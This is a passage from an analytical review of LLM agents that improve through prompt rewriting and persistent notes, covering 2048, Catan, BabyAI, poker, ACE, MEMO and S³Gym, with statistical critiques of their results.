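Two equal tiles contribute 1, a 64 next to a 32 contributes 1/2, and a 64 next to a 2 contributes 1/6. Boards therefore score higher when large tiles sit next to tiles they could soon merge with.

Results in the code arm remained erratic and varied more between games in later cycles. In four of the 300 games, the highest tile was 16 or 8. Even games played with random moves almost never end with such low tiles, so a fault in the code may have ended those games early.

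### Did randomness defeat the text?

The researchers think the text arm failed because a strategy written in advance suits predictable games but can't account for new tiles that appear at random. They say Claude may also have left out important details or buried them among irrelevant ones.

The code arm is strong evidence against the first explanation, because a value function is also written in advance and stays fixed for ten games, and the tiles were just as random. Fixed strategies can play 2048 very well. The researchers cite a 2014 program by Szubert and Jaśkowski that learned a value for each position and won more than 97% of its games.

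Randomness could also have hurt the text arm by making it hard to tell which strategies were better, but the code arm had the same difficulty and only half as many games per cycle to overcome it.

The comparison doesn't show that code is a better medium than text either, because the arms differed in at least three other ways:

- The code arm looked ahead by simulating moves, while GPT-4o chose each move from the board and the written strategy.
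- A program carried out the strategy in the code arm, and it applied the same function to every board without misreading one.
- Only the code arm had rollback.

Search probably explains part of the difference in scores between the two arms, but not the rise within the code arm, which used search from the first cycle. The score bands published for this arm imply an average of about 10,000 points. A straight line through that average with a slope of 473 starts near 3,000 and ends near 17,000. So tree search with Claude's early functions may have scored about twice as much as the text arm, and with the later functions several times as much as with the early ones. These figures are rough, and a straight line fits badly because of the jump at cycle 11, but most of the final advantage seems to have come from revising the function. How much rollback contributed is unknown, because the researchers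 did not publish a full run without it.

The experiment also shows that Claude could produce good 2048 strategies. It wrote functions that rewarded corner placement, snake patterns and smoothness, and a program using them sometimes won. Claude could also reach 512 by itself, whereas GPT-4o, with Claude's advice, reached it in only 1.5% of games. GPT-4o therefore probably applied the advice poorly, though the strategies Claude wrote as text may also have been worse than those it wrote as code.

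### The smallest trend the text arm could have shown

A flat-looking graph can hide a small improvement. Whether the text arm could have revealed one depends on how much scores vary between games played with the same strategy. With m games in each of R rounds and a standard deviation of σ between games, the standard error of the trend is:

SE = σ / √(m × R(R² − 1) / 12)

With 20 games in each of 25 rounds, the square root is √(20 × 1,300), or about 161. The researchers did not publish σ, so the values below are assumptions. The middle one, 1,000 points, fits the distribution of highest tiles best. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a trend at the usual 5% threshold if the trend is about 2.8 times its standard error.

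| Assumed σ (points) | Standard error (points per round) | Trend detectable 80% of the time | Same trend over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 4.3 | 12 per round | 290 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 17 per round | 420 points |
| 1,500 | 9.3 | 26 per round | 630 points |

The measured trend of 12.3 points per round adds up to about 300 points between the first round and the last. If σ was 1,000, that is almost exactly two standard errors, on the border of what researchers usually call significant. The text arm may have improved by a few hundred points, so "no improvement" is too strong a conclusion. The experiment could easily have missed a real rise of 300 points, which would still look flat on a graph because, with 20 games per round, the 95% confidence interval around each average would be about 470 points either way.

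The same calculation does rule out a large gain. With σ at 1,000, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 25 points per round, or 600 over the run. The code arm gained nearly 600 points in a single cycle. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the formula ignores that a good or bad rewrite affects all 20 games in a round together, but it would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion.

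### Settlers of Catan

In Settlers of Catan, players collect resources according to dice rolls, trade them and build roads, settlements and cities. The first player to reach ten victory points wins. In 2025, researchers had three language models play against AlphaBeta, a conventional game program that searches ahead. Each model played from a prompt, which it revised ten times between games. When revising, it could study the results and search the web.

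| Model | Average points, original prompt | Average points, revised prompt | Final games won | Prompt length (tokens) | Change between revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 1 of 10 | 754 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1 of 10 | 440 | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0 of 10 | 337 | 14% |

Claude's prompts grew into detailed plans for where to settle, which resources to favour and how to respond to opponents. GPT-4o made smaller changes, mostly to the parts about trading and the middle of the game. Mistral edited its prompt in response to its latest results and left most of the text unchanged.

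Claude's improvement of 3.5 points looks real despite the small sample. Assuming scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between games, the difference between two ten-game averages has a standard error of 1.1, so Claude's improvement is about three standard errors. The changes for GPT-4o (0.8) and Mistral (0.1) are both smaller than one standard error and can't be distinguished from chance.

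Claude's average results show that it played differently. Cities contributed 2.0 more points per game than before, development cards 1.3 more and the bonus for the largest army 1.2 more. Settlements contributed 1.2 fewer, presumably because a player gives up a settlement when upgrading it to a city. The average game lengthened from 81 turns to 136, but Claude also earned points faster. Excluding the two points each player starts with, it earned 5.2 points per game, up from 1.7.

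Claude doubled its points against AlphaBeta but still lost nine games out of ten. Because the reviser could look up strategy guides, the gain doesn't show that the model learned from its own games. A run without web access would have separated the effect of the guides from that of learning from past games.

The researchers also built an agent that wrote code to play Catan. Its results are hard to use because the scores in the paper's main table differ from those in the appendix. In the appendix, this agent averages 6.1 points with Claude, 4.5 with GPT-4o and 4.0 with Mistral, all higher than the simple prompted agents' scores. Yet the researchers write that it struggled to surpass those agents. In a later version of the paper, they focused on a new system that first explores how the game software works and then refines a compiled player through simulated games. This system won 54% of its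 games against AlphaBeta and beat the prompt-driven agents.

### One missing rule in a grid world

The largest gain came in a much simpler setting, BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only the area in front of it and must follow an instruction, such as going to a blue key. Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, tested a loop called RAPOA on five kinds of BabyAI task. All their runs used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025.

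The agent makes two model calls per step. The first describes the scene and the second picks an action, and each has its own prompt. A run lasts 20 cycles:

1. The agent attempts 20 newly generated episodes.
2. An analyser reads six of them and lists what went wrong or right, which of the two prompts was responsible and what to change, with the most serious problem first.
3. A second model call edits the prompt and changes as little as possible.
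4. The edited agent replays either the six episodes or all 20, depending on the setting, and must beat the current one by a set margin.
5. If it does, it must also do better on a fixed selection set of 20 other episodes.
6. If the edit fails, the loop tries the next problem on the list.

The researchers then tested the final prompts on 120 held-out episodes, made up of 20 new layouts played six times each.

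The hardest task, PutNext, requires the agent to put one object next to another. Fernandes and colleagues advertise a success rate of up to 72.5%, compared with 0% for a standard agent, but these figures come from two different agents. The standard agent, which uses a single prompt, stayed at or near zero even after optimisation. The agent that reached 72.5% started at 8.3%, which is still a very large improvement.

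The final prompt differed from the original mainly in a few sentences about dropping objects. In BabyAI, a dropped object lands on the square in front of the agent, so an agent that is next to the target and facing it has no free square to drop the object on. The new instruction was to drop the object only from two squares away, facing the target, so that it lands on the empty square between them.

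The human-written starting prompt had made this harder by instructing the agent to face the target directly in all cases. The proposer had a separate description of the environment that the solver never received, but it did not cover where dropped objects land. The rule therefore probably came from the records of failed attempts, although the model may also have known it from training, since BabyAI is public.

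In one appendix, Fernandes and colleagues attribute the whole jump to a single accepted edit, but their tables list four accepted edits in that run, the last of which raised the selection score from 60% to 70%. So the few sentences may have taken several attempts to get right.

How reliably the loop found the rule depended on the settings, and especially on the prompt it started from. The "guided" prompt explained each kind of task and how to plan, while the "plain" one only listed the actions and gave two tips. These are the held-out success rates on PutNext, with one optimisation run per setting:

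| Required improvement | Guided, checked on 6 episodes | Guided, checked on 20 | Plain, checked on 6 | Plain, checked on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.3% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0 | 77.5% | 41.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| 0.02 | 64.2% | 49.2% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 72.5% | 10.8% | no edit accepted | 13.3% |
| 0.10 | 63.3% | 8.3% | 9.2% | no edit accepted |

With the plain prompt, no setting produced a clear improvement. A loop may not get far in 20 cycles if it has to discover everything about a task from rare successes, but if it starts from a good explanation, it may need to find only what the explanation leaves out. With the guided prompt, the easier first check also did better in all four rows. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that when successes are rare, a stricter check rejects useful edits along with bad ones. Small selection sets also introduce errors, but the second check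 and the held-out episodes limit their effect here.

The average across all five tasks rose from 65.5% to 79.2% with the guided prompt, but only from 59.8% to 62.2% with the plain prompt. PutNext accounts for 94% of the gain with the guided prompt. Two of the other tasks were already close to 100%.

The single-prompt agent improved more broadly, from an average of 29.3% to about 48%. Most of its gain came from tasks that involve picking up one object, where success rose from 16.7% to 74.2%. Its original prompt described the pickup action as "pick up the object below you", but the action works on the object in front of the agent. The proposer had the correct description, so this gain may have come largely from passing on a fact that people had written down elsewhere.

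#### Keeping every edit

Fernandes and colleagues also ran the loop without an acceptance test, so it kept every edit. On PutNext, this run also produced the rule about dropping, in different words, and its best prompt scored 70.0% on held-out episodes. The loop kept editing after that, and its final prompt scored 8.3%.

The final prompt shows that later edits replaced the correct rule with two that contradict each other. One allowed the agent to drop an object only while facing the target from one step away, and the other required it to turn away first if it was facing the target. The loop had recorded every edit as accepted, so nothing in its history showed the proposer that the prompt had become worse.

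As with other optimisers, running the solver uses most of the tokens. One cycle on PutNext used about 10 million tokens, more than 98% of them for playing the game.

### Poker and blackjack

An older system, *Agent-Pro* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), tested its rewrites even more carefully. Its language models learned limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, against three opponents. Two were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the third was GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt.

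Before each action, the agent writes down what it believes about its own position and about the other players. After a game, it compares these beliefs with what happened, then writes guidelines for its own play and a description of the rules and opponents. The agent then replays the game with the same cards. If the new instructions don't improve the result within three retries, the loop discards them.

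Success on a replayed hand may only mean that the instructions fit that hand, so a second test uses new cards. A player with good cards will usually beat a better player with bad ones, so Agent-Pro deals four hands and has the players swap both hands and seats until each player has held every hand in every seat. With four players, this takes 4 × 4 = 16 games. Every player's average includes the same cards and positions, so most of the luck cancels out. If the new instructions do worse on this test, the loop tries another version, and if all versions fail, it goes back to an earlier branch.

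The final test used 100 new deals, each played in 16 arrangements, for a total of 1,600 games. These are the average chips won or lost per game:

| Model | Plain prompt | With written beliefs, no learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 |

Learning added 1.6 chips for GPT-4, 1.3 for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 for Llama. Reflexion, which keeps its notes without testing them, did slightly worse than the plain prompt with all three models. A human player averaged 5.7 chips.

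The researchers measured progress after every ten rounds. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 improved most in the early rounds, by as much as 2.1 and 2.3 chips respectively. Llama got worse in the first half of the run and recovered by 0.6 chips in the second. The models also developed different styles. Given the same bad hand, GPT-4 sometimes bluffed, GPT-3.5 tended to fold later in the game, and Llama folded at once to keep its losses small.

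In blackjack, learning did not help GPT-4, which won 40.6% of 900 games without it and 40.4% with it. The changes for GPT-3.5 (37.4% to 38.2%) and Qwen-72B (34.1% to 36.2%) are also within the range of chance. Llama-2-70B rose from 8.0% to 23.1%, far more than chance would explain. A model that plays badly can gain a lot from simple rules about when to stop drawing cards, while GPT-4 already played about as well as any tested method could make it play.

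These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The method of swapping cards and seats doesn't depend on the model, and other tests of strategy rewriting could use it.

### Why 2048 failed and other games did not

Poker, Catan and 2048 all involve luck, so luck alone can't explain the different outcomes. Two newer results also give no sign that luck makes written advice useless, though both concern agents that keep lessons between games as one part of a larger system. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a game modelled on Civilization that turns each game into lessons for the next, and reports that the agent did better in its fifth game than in its first on four maps. If that means one pair of games per map, an agent that learned nothing would do the same one time in 16. The Decoder's *AI agents win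 at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent for a card game with a great deal of chance, which won three of ten runs without a library of written tactics and six of ten with one. Ten runs are too few to establish the size of the gain.

The lack of an acceptance test is a better explanation, but not a sufficient one. RAPOA's run without a test shows that a loop can find a good prompt and then ruin it. If this had happened in 2048, some rounds in the middle of the run would have had much higher scores. Only about four of the 500 games scored above 5,000, so no round of 20 games can have scored high throughout, and rolling back to an earlier prompt would have helped little.

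The solver's ability to act on the new text probably matters most. On PutNext, the agent could already find, pick up and carry objects. It lacked one rule about the last move, which it needed to apply only once per episode. In poker, a note that an opponent folds too easily affects only a few decisions per game. In Catan, the prompt listed the legal actions by number, so a plan to favour cities helped the model choose among them.

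In 2048, the solver has to follow a strategy for hundreds of moves and work out how 16 squares will change on each one. Small errors add up, as they do in long arithmetic. If GPT-4o followed the advice to keep the largest tile in a corner on 99% of its moves, it would have about a 5% chance of following it for 300 moves in a row. A single slip doesn't always lose the game, but it often traps the large tile behind small ones.

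The model's ability also matters in the other games. Claude gained far more than GPT-4o or Mistral in Catan, and Llama gained least in poker. In those experiments the same model wrote the advice and followed it, so a weak model could fail at either step. In 2048, the better player wrote the advice for the worse one to follow.

This explanation is based on comparing experiments that differ in game, model and method, most of them with a single run per setting. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, though one would be fairly cheap to run. A newer model could play 2048 with and without Claude's final strategy, on the same random seeds, to see whether the text helps once the player is strong enough to follow it.

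## Keeping notes from past attempts

In RAPOA's run without an acceptance test, the prompt gained the right rule for dropping objects and then lost it, because every rewrite could change any part of the prompt. An agent can instead keep its lessons as separate notes and add to them over time. This preserves old lessons, including false ones. The notes are useful only if what the agent learned on past tasks applies to the next.

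### How rewriting loses lessons

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names two problems with rewritten prompts. One is brevity bias, the tendency of prompt optimisers to settle on short, general instructions. When used for writing software tests, one optimiser kept producing nearly the same sentence, which asked for tests that check whether the code behaves as expected. That instruction describes any test and omits everything specific to the program.

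Context collapse is a sudden loss of detail when a model rewrites a long text in full. The measured example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that keeps notes of strategies and code snippets and rewrites them as it works through a series of tasks. The tasks were from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes. The remaining text may have misled the agent, but this is a single example, so the difference could be due to chance.

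Lessons can also disappear gradually. If each rewrite keeps 98% of the lessons, only about 30% of the original ones survive 60 rewrites (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30).

### Adding entries instead of rewriting

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids full rewrites by storing its playbook as a list of short entries. Each has an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it did harm. ACE divides the proposer's work between a reflector and a curator:

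1. The solver attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons, which it can refine over several passes.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds the entries to the playbook and updates the counters. It also removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

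ACE never has a model rewrite the whole playbook, so one bad model response can't erase it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by running ACE on AppWorld with full rewrites. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, the average score on the standard test tasks was 53.3 without notes, 56.9 with full rewrites and 70.3 with added entries. Most of the gain therefore depended on adding entries instead of rewriting the playbook.

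The table shows results for the same model on five benchmarks. The optimiser learned from training tasks before each test. The AppWorld figures average four completion rates and include a harder set of tasks, so they are lower than those above. FiNER tests financial labelling, Formula tests financial calculation, DDXPlus tests medical diagnosis, and BIRD-SQL tests writing database queries.

| Test | No notes | GEPA | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
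|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| DDXPlus | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 | not reported |
| BIRD-SQL | 47.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 | not reported |

These are large gains for a model with fixed weights. AppWorld has many interfaces, each with its own rules, so notes can supply facts that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues expect a playbook to help much less on tasks such as HotpotQA, where a short instruction may be enough.

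ACE still needs good feedback. On AppWorld, it lost little without the correct answers, because failing code produces error messages. On FiNER, where the model must choose among 139 labels, removing the answers cut the gain from 7.6 points to 0.4. When ACE learned from the FiNER test questions as it worked through them, again without the correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, worse than with no notes.

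Occasional bad lessons do less damage. In another FiNER experiment, the researchers instructed the reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful advice and 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step. It fell below the starting score only when the advice was harmful at every step.

The gains also appeared on a newer model. GPT-5.1's average on the standard AppWorld tasks rose from 54.2 to 60.2 with a playbook learned in advance, and to 65.8 when learning continued during the test. With GEPA, the average was 56.2.

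ACE uses few tokens for learning because it doesn't score each new version of the playbook. In one AppWorld comparison, it used 39 million input tokens for learning, while GEPA used 204 million. But its long playbook uses more tokens afterwards, about 366,000 input tokens per task compared with 169,000 for GEPA's prompt. Caching reduces the difference in price, since the provider can store the unchanged part of a prompt and charge less for it.

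### When the notes don't carry over

AppWorld is a favourable test for notes because its tasks are related and use the same apps. Yusen Hu's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, looks beyond that setting and also examines whether the proposer itself can improve. Hu gave ACE's proposer a memory that persisted from task to task. In one version, the proposer first built this memory by retrying practice tasks. Neither version reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. When Hu used a smaller model, the proposer with a memory wrote a much larger playbook and the agent did worse, which suggests that unpruned notes can hurt performance.

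Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use, and found no consistent gain over agents that kept no notes. To see what agents could have learned from their failures, Hu audited 74 tasks that they often failed. All 74 tasks had benchmark problems, and in 35 of them the agent had also made a real mistake. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, the audit does not show that most of Toolathlon is faulty.

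Such tasks are especially bad for an agent that writes lessons. If the agent did the work correctly but received a failing score, the proposer may invent a mistake and add a rule against it. Hu's experiment does not establish that this is why ACE failed to help, and the variety of the tasks is another plausible reason.

#### The order of the tasks

The order of an agent's tasks also matters. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* when they retested two earlier systems on web-browsing tasks. The first, Agent Workflow Memory, summarises successful attempts as step-by-step procedures and puts all of them in the prompt. The second, ReasoningBank, also learns from failures, stores more general lessons, and retrieves only the notes that seem most relevant to the current task.

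ReasoningBank originally raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on 684 tasks from the WebArena benchmark from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues used a better harness with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, which succeeded on 54.8% of all 812 WebArena tasks without notes. With ReasoningBank, it averaged 56.3% over three runs, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory averaged 54.1%. On two other benchmarks, the changes ranged from −1.7 to +1.4 points.

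These runs used the benchmark's default order, which starts with easy tasks. The agent without notes succeeded on around 75% of the first tasks and fewer than 40% of those after about the 150th. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the success rate with ReasoningBank on WebArena went from 1.5 points above that of the agent without notes to 4.5 points below it. An easy start may help because the first notes come from tasks the agent understands, and those notes shape its later attempts.

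The notes got worse even though the proposer received the true outcome of each attempt. Ye and colleagues found many notes that recommended using an API, a way for programs to communicate directly with a website. The agent could act only through a browser, but the proposer didn't have this information. Adding a clearer description of the environment, detailed grading criteria and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

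Keeping notes also made the results less repeatable. In 17 of 24 comparisons of the two systems with the plain agent, results varied more between runs with notes. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. A chance difference early in a run can produce a different note, which then affects many later tasks.

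### MEMO: making notes compete

If prompts have to compete, a note that sounds plausible but loses games should soon be dropped. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined such a competition with a lasting memory and tested the combination on five text-based games. Players trade resources in SimpleNegotiation and bargain over money in TwoDollar. Kuhn Poker, played with three cards, and the Italian card game Briscola involve hidden cards. SimpleTak is a board game in which both players can see everything.

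MEMO maintains eight candidate prompts and runs for five generations:

1. Each candidate plays 50 games against the same model with its default prompt.
2. MEMO rates the candidates and keeps the best ones found so far.
3. The model reviews a sample of finished games and writes down lessons about rules, legal moves and strategy.
4. MEMO merges these lessons into a shared memory.
5. New candidates replace the weak ones. Some are variations in a randomly chosen style, such as aggressive or deceptive play, and others use lessons from the memory.

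In the next generation, three quarters of the candidates also receive a sample of the notes in their prompts. The whole run takes 8 × 5 × 50 = 2,000 games.

The rating system has to distinguish strong prompts from lucky ones. It is TrueSkill, which estimates each candidate's skill as an average μ with an uncertainty σ. MEMO ranks candidate c by:

S(c) = μ − κσ

The penalty κ is 1. Suppose one candidate has an estimated skill of 27 with an uncertainty of 4, and another has 25.5 with an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting the uncertainties gives scores of 23 and 24.5, so MEMO ranks the second candidate higher because its skill estimate is less uncertain.

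MEMO adds to its memory any new lesson that is unlike the existing ones. If a new lesson resembles an old one, MEMO merges them into an improved version. If the two contradict each other, it removes both. This avoids the kind of contradiction that ruined RAPOA's prompt, but it can also make MEMO delete a correct lesson because a false one contradicts it.

Replay gives MEMO more experience of unusual positions. MEMO stores the openings of past games and starts about 40% of new games from one of them. The chance of choosing an opening is proportional to (1/n)^0.6, where n is the number of times it has occurred. An opening that has occurred once is eight times as likely to be chosen as one that has occurred 32 times.

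#### Win rates

Xie and colleagues ran each prompt optimiser three times with GPT-4o-mini (2024). They then tested the final prompts from each run in 150 games of each type against three other models.

| Game | Default prompt | Fixed tree-of-thought prompt | GEPA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation | 31.3% | 26.3% | 36.8% | 54.9% |
| TwoDollar | 32.2% | 27.0% | 40.4% | 52.4% |
| Kuhn Poker | 39.1% | 51.7% | 52.2% | 55.6% |
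| Briscola | 0.3% | 45.1% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| SimpleTak | 21.4% | 23.8% | 26.9% | 41.8% |
| Reported average | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 49.5% |

A tree-of-thought prompt asks the model to consider several lines of reasoning before it chooses. This fixed prompt beat GEPA on average, but only because of the results on one game, Briscola. Without Briscola, MEMO averages 51%, GEPA 39%, the fixed prompt 32% and the default prompt 31%.

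With the default prompt, GPT-4o-mini won only 0.3% of its Briscola games. That is too low to be ordinary bad play, so the model was probably making some basic error. Briscola accounts for about a third of MEMO's average gain, and the fixed prompt did slightly better than MEMO there without playing any practice games. The gains in the negotiation games are better evidence that notes help. One lesson from SimpleNegotiation was that the two players value resources differently, which the rules do not state.

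MEMO's win rate also varied less between runs. Its standard deviation was 6.4% of the average, compared with 11.3% for GEPA and 44.9% for the default prompt, although three runs give only a rough estimate. The researchers chose some of MEMO's settings by testing them on TwoDollar and Kuhn Poker, which may have given it a slight advantage on those games.

#### How much comes from memory

Xie and colleagues also switched parts of MEMO on and off and concluded that memory contributed most. "Competition" here means rating and selecting prompts through games.

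| Parts in use (GPT-4o-mini) | TwoDollar | Kuhn Poker | Briscola | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 39.1% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| Competition | 24.7% | 54.7% | 2.0% | 27.1% |
| Memory | 34.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% | 34.2% |
| Competition and replay | 32.0% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| Competition and memory | 48.7% | 57.2% | 38.4% | 48.1% |
| All three | 52.4% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 50.2% |

Adding memory to competition alone raised the average by 21 points, but adding it to competition and replay raised the average by only 8.6, because replay had already fixed most of the problem in Briscola. Memory made the clearest difference in TwoDollar, where it added more than 20 points with or without replay. In Kuhn Poker, competition alone produced nearly all of the gain.

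Memory also worked much better with competition than without it. In a separate TwoDollar test against the default prompt, giving notes to every candidate did worse than giving them to three quarters (46.0% versus 61.1%). Candidates without notes presumably help because they can still find strategies that the notes would discourage.

#### Comparison with reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. UnstableBaselines, which trains a model's weights through self-play, used 38,000 games, 19 times as many as MEMO.

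| Game (Qwen2.5-7B) | Default prompt | UnstableBaselines | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation | 24.0% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| TwoDollar | 17.1% | 30.4% | 48.4% |
| Kuhn Poker | 45.3% | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Briscola | 2.8% | 53.3% | 31.1% |
| SimpleTak | 15.1% | 47.3% | 34.0% |
| Average | 20.9% | 45.0% | 44.3% |

The averages are almost equal, so MEMO needs fewer games to reach this level. The researchers conclude that notes work best for negotiation and games with hidden information, while reinforcement learning is better when everything is visible. The negotiation results support the first part, but reinforcement learning also won by a wide margin in Briscola, where players can't see each other's cards. SimpleTak is the only game without hidden information, and a second training system, SPIRAL, reached only 32.7% on it, slightly less than MEMO. Another explanation is that a few written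 rules help a small model bargain but don't help it plan a sequence of moves.

#### Using the notes elsewhere

Xie and colleagues next used the prompt and notes from one game in each of the others. GPT-4o-mini's win rate rose in 14 of the 20 combinations. Notes from TwoDollar raised it by 26.4 points in SimpleTak, more than SimpleTak's own notes did. This suggests that much of the benefit came from general advice about taking turns and planning.

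Notes from Briscola, however, lowered the win rate by 7.1 points in SimpleTak and by 4.4 in TwoDollar. With 50 matches per combination, drops of this size could be due to chance. Notes from SimpleNegotiation and SimpleTak did not raise the win rate in Briscola.

GPT-4o-mini's notes also helped some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved in all three games tested, including by 35 points in TwoDollar. Grok 4 Fast, the stronger player, gained 23 points in TwoDollar but lost about 8 in Briscola and 6 in Kuhn Poker, where it already did well. The researchers suspect that the notes interfered with Grok's own, better strategies. If so, an agent's notes may become harmful when its owner upgrades the model, so the agent should retest them. Nobody seems to have tested MEMO itself on current models.

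### Summaries or complete records

An agent with a long enough context window can read the full record of its past attempts instead of turning them into lessons. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on seven text-based games, using seven models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each model played 30 exploration episodes, plus three test episodes before the first exploration episode and after every third one. In most games, exploration had easier rules or a smaller board than the tests. In Minesweeper, for example, the model had two extra lives during exploration but none in the tests. During exploration, the model scored each of its own moves but never saw the official score. In later episodes, it received either the raw history or its own summary of it, both of which included the scores it had given its moves.

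#### A measure that rewards noise

The benchmark's main measure of improvement is the area above the starting score. Let y(x) be the test score after x exploration episodes:

AUC⁺ = ∫₀³⁰ max(0, y(x) − y(0)) dx

AUC⁺ counts scores above the starting score but ignores those below it, so an agent that learns nothing can still get a positive result from random variation. If the agent's true ability stays constant and its test scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, its expected AUC⁺ is about 15s.

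With only three episodes per test, s can be large. The highest AUC⁺ in Snake was 37.4, for Gemini 3.5 Flash with raw history. Its scores averaged 8.5 and peaked at 13.0, so a standard deviation of 2 is plausible. That alone would produce an AUC⁺ of about 30.

An unlucky first test inflates AUC⁺ further. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 had an AUC⁺ of 548 with raw history and 33 with summaries. The published averages and peaks imply that its first score was below 29 with raw history and above 31 with summaries, although it had no experience to draw on yet in either case. Raw history still did better in this game, with an average score of 44.0 compared with 33.5 for summaries, but the AUC⁺ figures exaggerate the difference.

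#### Which works better

Shi and colleagues compared summaries with raw history using AUC⁺ divided by the starting score, which counts a low start twice. Average test scores avoid this problem and give a different result in some games. The table counts how many of the seven models did better with each approach, excluding ties.

| Game | Relative gain: summary / history | Average score: summary / history |
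|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Nullify | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Trust Evolution | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Chess | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Minesweeper | 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 |
| Snake | 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

The researchers conclude that summaries work when a short rule captures the lesson, and that raw history works better when success depends on exact details. Summaries suit Tetris, where a model can apply the advice to keep the surface of the blocks flat in any game. They also suit Nullify, an arithmetic puzzle where a model can always aim for two opposite numbers that cancel out. Raw history suits Plants vs. Zombies better. GPT-5.5's summary for that game contained sensible advice to defend early and cover threatened lanes, but didn't specify what to place where and when.

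Shi and colleagues list Minesweeper and Snake as games where raw history is better, but the evidence for these two is weaker, since five of seven models had higher average scores with summaries. Across all the games, summaries led in 25 comparisons and raw history in 21 when measured by relative gain. By average score, summaries led in 27 and raw history in 19. Neither approach is clearly better overall, so a developer would have to try both.

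#### Good judgement and later gains

S³Gym also tests whether an agent that judges its moves well goes on to improve. The researchers compared the models' own scores with the official rewards for 116,117 moves. In five games, the two agreed on whether a move earned a positive reward 82% to 88% of the time. Most moves earned no reward, which makes this agreement less impressive. Agreement was 66.5% in Trust Evolution, where the reward depends on an opponent's hidden strategy, and 49.6% in Chess, a puzzle about tracking many pieces at once.

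Better judgement was not followed by larger gains. The correlation between agreement during exploration and the change in the next test score was −0.01, and −0.02 for a measure that also includes the size of the reward. Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent must both recognise a good move and turn it into a rule it can follow.

This is plausible, and the gap between good advice and good play in 2048 also supports it. But the near-zero correlation is weak evidence for it, because each change in score is the difference between two three-episode averages. In games with rare rewards, that difference is mostly noise, which would hide a real relationship.

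#### Putting the experience into the weights

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own attempts, keeping the moves it had rated highly and dropping or correcting the others. They tested it after each of 19 training rounds, with no notes in its prompt. In Trust Evolution, its score rose from 0 to as much as 30 and was above 0 in 18 of the 19 tests. Its gains in Chess and Snake were slight or temporary, and its scores in Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris stayed at 0.

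In Plants vs. Zombies, the score dropped from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed at 6 in every later test. Training can therefore make bad behavior persist too. Qwen3-8B was not one of the seven models that used notes, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better for the same model.

### Knowledge files against prompt optimisers

*Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison most favourable to notes. In its system, the agents stay fixed and only a shared knowledge base changes. After attempting a task, each agent posts what it learned to a discussion of that task, where other agents can support or dispute its claims. A second discussion is for finding lessons that apply across tasks. A model then condenses the surviving claims, with the conditions under which each holds, into files for the next generation of agents.

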